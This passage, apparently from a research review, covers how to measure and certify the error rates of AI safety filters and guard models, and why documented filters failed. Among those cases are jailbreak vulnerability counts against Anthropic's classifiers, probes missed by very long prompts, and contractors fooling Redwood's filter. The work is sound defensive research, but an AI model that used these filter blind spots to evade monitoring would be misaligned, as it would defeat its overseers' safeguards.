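This is a good estimate but a weak guarantee. Finding no harm in 1,000 of the remaining 960,600 outputs is still compatible with a harm rate of 0.3% among them, which would mean about 2,900 more misses and a total miss rate of about 26%. To rule out more than 500 extra misses in that group, the developer would have to label about 5,800 of its outputs and find no harm. Skipping the low-scoring outputs saves the most labels, but it also hides the filter's worst errors, because harmful outputs that the filter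 fails to recognize get low scores.

Poms and colleagues used weighted sampling to estimate F1 from few labels, but their method has the same limitation, because certifying a 1% miss rate is much harder than estimating F1.

### Adding a model's judgments

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from a model. Let $Z$ be the human label for an item (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $g$ the model's label. With $L$ items that people have labelled and $U$ others that only the model has labelled, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

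$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{model only}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{human}} (Z - \lambda g)$$

The first term is the model's answer, and the second corrects it by the average difference between people's labels and the model's labels on the same items. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a generator's outputs break the policy. The model flags 2.0% of 100,000 outputs. People label 1,000 others and find that 1.5% break the policy, while the model flags 2.2% of those 1,000. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 2.0% + 1.5% − 2.2%, or 1.3%. The model flags too many outputs, and the correction removes that bias.

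How many human labels this saves depends on how closely the model agrees with people. If the model flagged 14 of the 15 outputs that people called harmful, the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels alone. The best choice of $\lambda$, about 0.64, raises that to about 2,400. With a poor model, the best $\lambda$ is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so a well-chosen $\lambda$ never makes the estimate less precise than those labels alone.

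Adding model labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by very little. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers was better and agreed with people 68% of the time, but the correlation between its judgments and theirs was only 0.18. With a correlation that low, even unlimited model labels reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 3%.

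Rare misses are a problem here too. In the million-output example, a random sample of 1,000 passed outputs has only about a 40% chance of containing any harmful ones. If it contains none, the correction can't account for harmful outputs that the model overlooks. If the model and the filter miss the same kinds of harmful output, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally much too high. It is right on average over many samples, but that doesn't help much when a developer has only one.

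### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

The tests so far take the filter as given. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that this works for any scoring model as long as the new items come from the same source as the labelled ones and a stricter threshold never increases the error in question. For a miss rate, the rule is to block enough that

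$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful calibration examples and $k$ is how many of them the filter misses. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next harmful item as if it were a miss. With $k = 0$, the rule requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, so a 1% target needs at least 99 harmful examples and a threshold low enough to catch them all. With 299 examples, the threshold can let two through.

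The guarantee needs a third as many examples as the zero-miss rule because it holds only on average. If many developers each collected 99 harmful examples and set the threshold just below their lowest score, their miss rates would average 1%. But about 37% of the developers would have a miss rate above 1%, and one in 20 would have a miss rate above 3%. A developer who did the same with 299 examples would have a 95% chance of a miss rate under 1%.

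Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared both kinds of guarantee in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), using filters that score a chatbot's output as it appears. They recommend the stronger guarantee when a single violation is costly and there are enough calibration examples. In their main experiments, the guarantee covered false alarms, and a guarantee on one type of error doesn't limit the other. Both methods kept the false-alarm rate under control, but with scores from the guard model Llama Guard, the filters caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in one red-teaming dataset. On another dataset, with scores from a model trained for that task, they caught nearly all.

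The meaning of a guarantee also depends on which share it limits. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control on phone-operating agents so that, on average, harmful actions the agent carries out by itself make up at most 1% of all actions. The miss rate is instead a share of harmful actions only. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, an agent with no filter already meets the 1% limit.

### Calibrating on noisy labels

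Random errors in the calibration labels usually make these methods too cautious. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested a related method in which an image classifier gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated it on labels from a single annotator, about 5% of which differed from the majority's label, the sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. The wrong labels made the classifier look worse than it was, so the method produced larger sets.

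That caution can make a system useless. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets a model answer only when it can keep errors within a limit. Flipping 1% of the calibration labels lowered the share of questions answered by 1.9 percentage points. Flipping 10% lowered it from 84.9% to 8.5%, though the model stayed within the error limit. *SCOPE* (2026) applies a similar method to models that judge other models' answers. With 20% of labels flipped, errors stayed under the 10% target, but in many settings the judge declined almost every case.

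For a filter with a guaranteed miss rate, the effect of label errors depends on whether harmless examples are marked harmful or harmful ones are marked harmless. Suppose ten of 299 calibration examples marked harmful are really harmless and score close to zero. The rule allows two misses, so the threshold has to drop far enough to block at least eight of these ten, and the filter will then block nearly everything.

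Suppose that 10% of harmful items are coded threats, which raters always mark harmless and the filter always passes. None of them are in the harmful calibration set, so the method sets a threshold that misses 1% of the other harmful items, and the filter appears to meet its target. The true miss rate is 10.9%. Einbinder and colleagues found a similar failure when they relabelled items from the rarest class as the most common one, which pushed the success rate below the promised 90%. They also prove that no guarantee can hold for every kind of noise and every score.

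*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold when labels are wrong at random and the developer knows how often. This correction could undo the excess caution, but not the failure with coded threats, because those labeling errors aren't random.

### What wrong test labels hide

A larger test set reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of wrong labels. Let $w$ be the share of items marked harmless that are really harmful. If these are no harder for the filter than other harmful items, a filter with miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ will appear to have a false-alarm rate of

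$$(1-w)\,f + w\,(1-m)$$

A perfect filter blocks every harmful item, including those mislabelled as harmless, so its apparent false-alarm rate is $w$, the fraction of items labelled harmless that are actually harmful. If $w$ is 1%, any filter that scores below 1% must be passing some of those harmful items, so a worse filter can get a better score on this test.

Harmless items wrongly marked as harmful can make a filter appear to miss harmful items. If 3% of the items marked harmful are mislabeled in this way, a zero-miss test with 299 items contains about nine harmless ones. A perfect filter would let all nine through and fail the test. Having experts check the 299 labels a second time is therefore a good use of their time, and the number is manageable.

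Even if nobody made a mistake, a filter would still disagree with some of the labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the best score any classifier could reach, given how uncertain the labels are. For example, suppose 90% of raters would call half the items harmful, 10% would call the other half harmful, and each item gets one rater's label. No filter can then have a balanced error below 10%, so a filter with an error of 11% can improve by at most one percentage point on this test.

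### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

When a model grades the test items, a developer can correct the total for the grader's known error rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. Let $p$ be the share of items the grader flags, $s$ its sensitivity (another name for recall) and $c$ its specificity (one minus its false-alarm rate). The same algebra that turns a noisy score back into a true probability then gives the true share of harmful items:

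$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of the outputs that a filter passed. The corrected share is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.88} \approx 1.1\%$$

Nearly two-thirds of the grader's flags are wrong.

The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 97% instead of 98%, the corrected share is zero, and if it is 99%, the share is 2.2%. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless items with trusted labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two comments from peer reviews make a similar point. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. With three errors in 94, the true error rate could be from about 0.7% to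 9%, so the study includes this uncertainty in its final ranges.

With even fewer labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from only three labels on a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing, because with $p = 0$ the formula can't give a positive result. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on a customer-service system flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

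The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new items as on the items used to measure those rates. This is doubtful for outputs that have already passed a filter, since any harmful ones left are probably hard to recognise. If the grader catches only 45% of these harmful outputs instead of 90%, the true share in the example is 2.3%, twice the corrected estimate.

### HaloGuard's 1,420 failures

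A more direct approach is to recheck the test labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, presents a guard model for user requests. It also reviews 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with the labels of public English test sets, checking each case against the guard's own written policy. The review found that the test label was wrong in 731 cases, the guard was wrong in 648, and 41 were ambiguous.

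Label errors were concentrated among the apparent misses, the requests that the guard passed but the tests labelled harmful. Of these, 77% were mislabelled, including a request for a joke about men and one for a plan for world domination. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabelled. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

| HaloGuard 1.0, smaller version | Original labels | After the review |
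|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| F1 | 0.909 | 0.953 |

The report attributes the lower false-alarm rate almost entirely to the larger number of harmless items after relabelling, but that doesn't quite fit the counts. If 490 false alarms are 4.3% of the total, there are about 11,400 harmless items, and adding some 700 more would lower the rate only to about 3.9%. Averaging over test sets of different sizes might explain the rest of the drop.

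The larger concern is that the review covered only the guard's failures. Rechecking failures can only turn errors into correct answers, so the score can only go up. Suppose a filter passes 100 of 1,000 items marked harmful, and a review finds that 60 of those 100 were harmless. The corrected miss rate is 40 out of 940, or 4.3%. Now suppose the test set also contains 50 coded threats that were wrongly marked harmless and that the filter passes. The review doesn't cover them because the filter's decisions match the labels, but the true miss rate is 90 out of 990, or 9.1%.

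HaloGuard learned from the same policy that the review used to decide whether HaloGuard or the original label was right, so the review is more likely to settle a disputed case in HaloGuard's favour. The corrected F1 of 0.953 therefore can't be compared with the scores of other guards on the original labels, since their misses probably include some of the same mislabelled requests.

The 77% figure is still good evidence that these test sets mark many harmless requests as harmful. But to measure a filter's error rates fairly, a developer would also have to recheck a random sample of the cases where the filter and the label agree. The reviewers shouldn't know the filter's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it.

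### When nobody may read the traffic

All of these methods need some labels from the traffic the filter will face, but privacy rules or contracts sometimes forbid people to read that traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, October 2026) tests whether a second model can judge the filter's decisions instead. The second model receives the text and the filter's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. It learns to do this from public datasets.

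To simulate unfamiliar traffic, the team prepared the second model with examples from 12 of 13 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples. The simplest alternative, assuming that the guard is always right, is as accurate as the guard itself.

| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Best accuracy at predicting whether the guard is right |
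|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

With only two possible verdicts, predicting that the guard is wrong means giving the opposite verdict, so the second model is in effect another filter. This makes the gain of up to 26 percentage points less surprising, since GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than a guard with two billion parameters. In the strictest setting, where even a model may see only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of the text, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1.

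GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities when it served as the second model. The smaller models did, but their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. An estimate of the guard's overall accuracy based on such probabilities could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. The best second model for each guard could accept between 24% and 36% of the guard's decisions, keeping only those most likely to be right, with an error rate of at most 10%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a stronger automated check. They advise against reading its scores as the guard's accuracy in deployment. The cut-off for accepting a verdict still has to come from labelled data, and the 10% error rate may not hold on traffic that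 differs from those 13 datasets.

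## What caused the documented failures of safety filters?

Wrong or missing labels explain only some of the documented failures of safety filters. In other cases, the developer's list of forbidden content left out whole kinds of harm, or the filter wasn't given the text it needed. One apparent failure turned out to be a software bug. The best evidence about causes comes from developers who changed one part of a filter, kept the rest much the same and measured the difference. Without such a comparison, explanations of a failure are often guesses.

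### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced forbidden images with black ones. Its developers did not document how the filter worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. The filter uses CLIP to turn an image into a list of numbers, $e(x)$. It compares this list with 17 stored ones, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which CLIP had computed from words or phrases for forbidden concepts, and blocks the image if

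$$\cos\big(e(x),\,c_k\big) > \tau_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_k$. If the image resembles one of three other concepts, all depictions of children, the filter lowers the thresholds for all 17.

The developers had published the lists of numbers but withheld the words behind them to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 terms exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex rather than violence or gore, so the filter let violent images through, even those showing children.

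More labels would not have fixed the Stable Diffusion filter's failure to stop violence, because someone first had to decide that it should. Keeping the filter's words secret made the problem worse, because developers who built products on Stable Diffusion had no easy way to learn that they needed a second filter for violence.

The filter also blocked harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the filter's "NSFW" ("not safe for work") concept. A labelled test set with ordinary pictures of well-known people could have exposed this error before release. The thresholds may also have contributed, but we can't tell without a record of how the developers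 chose them.

*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the filter blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of the generated set. Some were false alarms, including images for the term "system clock". The 1.76% includes both correct and wrong blocks, so it is not an error rate.

### Toxicity filters and minority groups

Labels are a more likely cause when filters block harmless text by or about minorities. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model less toxic by filtering its training text, filtering its outputs and steering it as it wrote. All three methods reduced toxicity, according to both human raters and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the outputs that the classifier scored above 0.75 to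 be non-toxic. In one heavily filtered version, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This is partly the usual effect of low prevalence on precision. Once a filter has made toxic text rare, a larger share of the remaining flags are wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed. But this doesn't explain why so many of the wrong flags involved one word.

A comparison of dialects gives stronger evidence of bias. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model continue tweets in African American English and tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, 25 times each. At least one continuation had a toxicity score above 0.5 for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters judged 100 samples from each group and found almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The samples were small and the raters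 agreed only moderately, so a small real difference is possible.

Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective API learned from comments written by people, which differ from a language model's output. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, instead blame two faults in the labelled data. Raters who don't know African American English often label harmless sentences as toxic. Toxic comments also often target minorities, so a filter learns to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity even if every label is right. OpenAI's moderation filter learned to treat "all immigrants" the same way.

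These faults need different remedies. Wrongly labelled examples need to be relabelled by people who know the dialect, or at least by raters with better instructions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A skewed set of examples needs more harmless text containing the same words.

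Xu and colleagues tested four methods of reducing toxicity, all based on the same labelled comments. One steering method raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white American English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers had already dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters called toxic, so removing the most disputed labels did not remove the bias. Because the methods shared their data, the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from wrong labels and how much from skewed examples.

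### Are newer guard models better?

Current guard models still flag text about some groups more often than text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on sentences from the web.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
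| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are high because every sentence in this part of the study had already set off at least one filter for training data. That also makes the gaps hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a plain list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of them. Many of these sentences may come from pornographic pages, so the guard could be reacting to the sexual content rather than the nationality. A better test would change only the name of the group in each sentence.

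The study also reports that human annotators would keep 91.3% of what the guards flagged in a sample of 500 sentences. This is not a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the sentences to include many disagreements between systems, and the two annotators were deciding whether to remove a text from training data, not whether a chatbot should say it. The study shows a difference between groups but does not establish whether labels, policies or the web pages themselves caused it.

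Sabadin and colleagues come closer to testing a cause, using sentences that contain the same word but use it differently. Some contain reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. In a 2021 test that they describe, four systems got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of such slurs right, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They attribute the difference to training data that contain plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly slurs. If so, adding more examples of friendly slurs should help.

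They then tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current guard models. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above harmless lookalikes, and compared this with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The system did worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

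Changing the threshold can't solve this problem, because blocking less spares more harmless speech but also lets through more abuse aimed at the same speakers. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a moderation company, propose that filters should classify a message by what it does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of by its wording. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether such a filter would treat languages more evenly.

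### Anthropic's filters and missing context

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. Language models wrote the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so the labels came from the written rules. One classifier read the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it appeared.

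The classifier that checked answers did not receive the request, and some answers look harmless without it. Suppose an answer is harmful after one request in ten and harmless after the other nine. A classifier that receives only the answer will learn to score it at about 0.1, no matter how many correct labels it is trained on.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a replacement classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The developers used the same kind of training data as before and gave the new classifier no special training for this task. Paid testers then looked for serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design.

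The rate fell by about half, and the main change was what the filter could read. But the new classifier was also a larger model than the earlier answer checker, and it guarded a different chatbot. The numbers are also small, since the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. Two later versions that also read both sides of the conversation had 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000, which makes the drop harder to attribute to chance, though the later versions also used newer models.

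The second generation also refused less: its final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the first generation had raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points. Reading the request with the answer probably explains only a small part of this improvement, because a system with the older design refused just 0.073% in the 2026 comparison. The first classifier to read both refused 0.038%, slightly less than the final version.

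An early prototype had refused far more because Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness. They then changed both the underlying model and the written rules, so the lower refusal rate can't be attributed to either change alone. But they say a list of permitted subjects is essential for limiting wrong refusals, so the written policy is at least part of the remedy.

Judging from the output that reached the user, one tester appeared to have completely broken the first-generation classifier. The team found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens.

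### A label for every token

The second generation also had to deal with labels that were right for a whole exchange but wrong for parts of it. Its first stage is a probe that gives a score after every token, but each training exchange has only one label. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, even though it contains nothing harmful.

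The developers dealt with this by giving each position $t$ in the text its own weight in the loss:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$, which the developers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If an exchange had only three positions, with scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last would get about 99% of the weight. The label then mostly affects the highest-scoring passage, and the harmless opening can keep its low score.

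Using the weights and the averaging together stopped more attacks than using either alone. The probe also did better when it used activations from all of the model's layers. But the developers trained the probe on about a quarter of their labeled examples and found that adding more did not improve it.

### Google's probes on very long prompts

Google's probes for cyberattack requests worked poorly on prompts much longer than those in their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. The table shows four of the probes.

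| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 500-token prompt the average is 1.2, but in a prompt of a million tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens it rates as more relevant, but a million other tokens can outweigh them.

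Either of two changes fixed the attention probe's failure on long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data cut its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The other change was to use a window probe, which worked even though it was trained only on shorter prompts. It computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. The failure therefore came from a mismatch between the training data and the way the attention probe combined its scores.

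The threshold may also have contributed to the misses, because Kramár and colleagues chose it without long prompts. The attention probe missed most long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, which suggests that length lowered its scores on both. A separate threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks, but error rates at a single threshold can't confirm this.

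Judging a prompt by its highest token score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because more tokens give more chances for a harmless one to score high by accident. One probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Conversations with several turns are a separate problem. The plain average missed 63.3% of the attacks in them and the window probe missed 26.3%, even though the training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as a filter, missed 13.5%. The training conversations were synthetic and may have differed too much from the test conversations, but the published results do not establish whether this caused the misses.

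### Redwood's filter for injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to build a filter that would almost never fail. The filter, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), reads three sentences of a story and a machine-written fourth, and blocks the fourth if it introduces an injury.

The final version was trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors wrote about 6,400 of these to fool earlier versions, and GPT-3 produced another 12,500 by paraphrasing some of the contractors' work. The threshold was so low that the filter blocked any sentence it rated at least 0.18% likely to contain an injury.

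In a random test set of about 100,000 examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the filter missed two of them. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 0.26%. The filter also blocked 24.5% of the harmless sentences. This did little damage because the generator could write another sentence, and raters noticed almost no loss of quality. The same threshold would be far too strict for a chatbot that refuses outright.

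Training on the contractors' examples made the filter harder to fool but did not eliminate failures. The average time people needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26. On the random test set, the filter and a version trained without those examples each missed two injuries, so any difference in ordinary reliability was too small to measure.

Wrong labels probably don't explain much of the filter's behaviour on ordinary stories. Although 89% of the training examples had only one label, two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the random test set. If each marked about 2.4% of the items as injuries, their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was about 0.92. They disagreed on 10.2% of the examples written to fool the filter, so labels were less reliable on the cases where the filter was weakest.

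The model's small size (304 million parameters) is a more likely cause. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability, and Redwood's later analysis supports this. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' examples as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them as injuries. It had failed to learn from thousands of similar training examples.

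Redwood also concluded that most of those examples were borderline, so the filter had seen few blatant failures in training. One of its researchers later found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. Redwood said its first announcement had been too positive, and suggested that larger models, more blatant examples and more frequent retraining could have helped. It had not tested these changes separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

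### Causes and remedies

| Case | Most likely cause | Would better labels have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter passed violent images | The list of forbidden concepts left out violence | Not until the policy covered violence |
| Stable Diffusion's filter blocked harmless pictures of Trump | An association in CLIP, perhaps made worse by the thresholds | Probably, by exposing the error before release |
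| Toxicity filters overrated text by or about minorities | Wrong labels, skewed examples and text unlike the training data, in unknown proportions | Yes, from raters who know the dialect, along with more harmless examples |
| Guard models flagged text about some groups more often | Unknown | Unknown |
| Filters blocked harmless uses of reclaimed slurs | Probably too few such examples in training | Probably |
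| Anthropic's first filters passed answers that were harmful only in context | The classifier for answers did not see the request | No |
| Anthropic's early prototype refused too much | The developers put robustness first | Unclear, because they changed several things at once |
| Users received text after Anthropic's classifier had flagged it | A software bug | No |
| Google's probes missed attacks in very long prompts | No long prompts in training, and scores that long prompts diluted | Yes, but a new probe design worked almost as well and cost less to train |
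| Google's probes missed attacks in conversations with several turns | Unknown | Unknown, since the training data already included such conversations |
| People could still fool Redwood's injury filter | Probably a small model and too few blatant examples | Possibly, together with a larger model |
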